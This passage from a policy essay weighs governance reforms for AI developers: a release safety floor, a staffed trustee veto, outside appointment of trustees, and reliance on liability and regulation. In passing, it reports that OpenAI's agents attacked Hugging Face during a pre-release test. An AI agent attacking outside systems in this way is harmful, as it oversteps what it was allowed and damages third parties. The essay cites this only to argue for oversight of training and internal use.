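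Neither change would do much while the law remains so deferential to directors. In the invented release, a board that had studied the risk for two months would probably defeat a suit by the attorney general as easily as one by a shareholder. Citizens can enforce the Clean Air Act partly because it leads to measurable limits on pollution, which the balancing requirement does not.

### A safety floor

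A safety floor would forbid any release above a certain level of danger, no matter how much money it would earn. For example, a charter could prohibit any release with more than a 1 in 10,000 estimated chance of catastrophe. The hypothetical release, at 1 in 1,000, would exceed that limit by a factor of ten, so the directors would not get to weigh $20 billion against the danger.

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely. The developer's own staff would face heavy pressure to produce an estimate below the limit. Outside assessors would be less conflicted, but they could still underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, which would let a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe pass. A precise number in the charter might give the public more confidence than is justified.

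A floor based on observable steps would be easier to enforce. The charter could forbid a release until independent testers had spent at least six weeks with the finished model and confirmed that certain dangerous abilities were absent or under control. A judge could check whether the testing had happened and what it had confirmed without deciding how likely a catastrophe was. The rule should also cover training and internal use, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

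The strongest objection to a firm rule is that it can become a bad one. Testers might not look for a danger that nobody had thought of in 2026, or might block a model that would have helped people defend themselves against a more dangerous one. Competitors without a floor would carry on, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause. A developer could allow exceptions if both its board and its guardians approved them in public. This would weaken the rule, but an exception that directors must explain publicly is harder to misuse than a balancing test that allows almost anything.

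It is also unsettled whether Delaware's courts would enforce such a floor in a PBC's charter, but the legislature could settle this with one sentence in the statute.

### A trustee veto, with a staff to use it

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors but cannot stop an ordinary release. Anthropic could give the trustees the power to halt a release or a large training run, a power OpenAI's safety committee already has. A temporary halt would be enough in most cases, since ninety days would let the trustees examine the evidence, argue with the board and, if necessary, elect new directors.

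A veto is of little use to part-time trustees who learn about a danger from the people they are supposed to check. The Trust would need its own staff, with continuous access to test results and the right to speak privately with employees. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Selling 1% of the Fund's stock would raise about $700 million, enough to pay this staff for 35 years. The Trust should receive the money in advance, so that executives could not cut it off during a dispute.

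This would answer much of Weiss's concern about competence, although the staff would still know less about a model than the engineers who built it. It would also partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint that the Trust is not an AI safety body.

Stronger guardians would also give owners a stronger reason to get rid of them. Fortune (2026) observes that Unilever spun off its whole ice cream business, after which the guardians at Ben & Jerry's could no longer impose costs on Unilever. An AI developer's founders could try something similar by moving their researchers and models to a new company. A serious veto would therefore have to cover transfers of models and important technology as well as releases, though it could not stop the researchers from resigning.

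Trustees might also misuse the veto. They could block a valuable medical model by being too cautious, and the patients it would have helped would have no vote either. A 90-day limit would keep most mistakes from becoming very expensive. But at the rates in Anthropic's contracts, even a 90-day delay could cost billions of dollars, so trustees would probably use the veto rarely.

### Should outsiders choose the trustees?

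Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. People tend to choose others they know and trust, so a board that becomes too friendly with management can stay that way for decades. A charter could instead assign each seat to a different outside body. A national academy of sciences might choose one trustee, a government institute that tests AI models another, and an international health organization a third.

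This is the only reform here that could give people outside the United States a regular part in the decisions. It would also make it much harder for one person to influence every appointment. Company law can accommodate such outside appointments. In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 workers, though the chair, whom the shareholders' side normally chooses, can break ties.

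Outside bodies may choose trustees badly. A scientific academy could treat the seat as an honor for a distinguished member who knows little about AI, and a government could appoint someone to protect its military interests. Anthropic might also become a large donor to the institutions that choose its trustees, especially once the Fund starts giving money away. The charter would have to require expertise in AI safety for at least some seats and bar the Fund from supporting any appointing body.

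Having several bodies appoint the trustees would be safer than having one, but the trustees would also be slower to agree. The delay could matter a great deal if they had only a few days to stop a release, though it would not matter much for choosing directors once a year.

### Can only outside law do this work?

Many people who accept these criticisms conclude that governments should rely on liability, insurance and regulation instead of hoping for better company structures. Liability makes a company pay for harm up to the limit of what it owns, and compulsory insurance adds an insurer with a reason to inspect the company and charge more for dangerous conduct. The United States requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Neither liability nor insurance could raise $100 trillion, so only rules that prevent the harm would be enough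 for the worst catastrophes. Regulation can apply those rules to every developer, including those that never wanted a mission guardian. This is a powerful argument, and no reform inside Anthropic would restrain its competitors. But legislators usually write rules for dangers they already understand, while a developer's directors may see an alarming test result months before any official hears of it. Until a law covers that danger, whoever controls the company decides how to respond. Governments could also improve that decision by requiring every large developer to give independent safety staff access to its test results and the power to delay a release.
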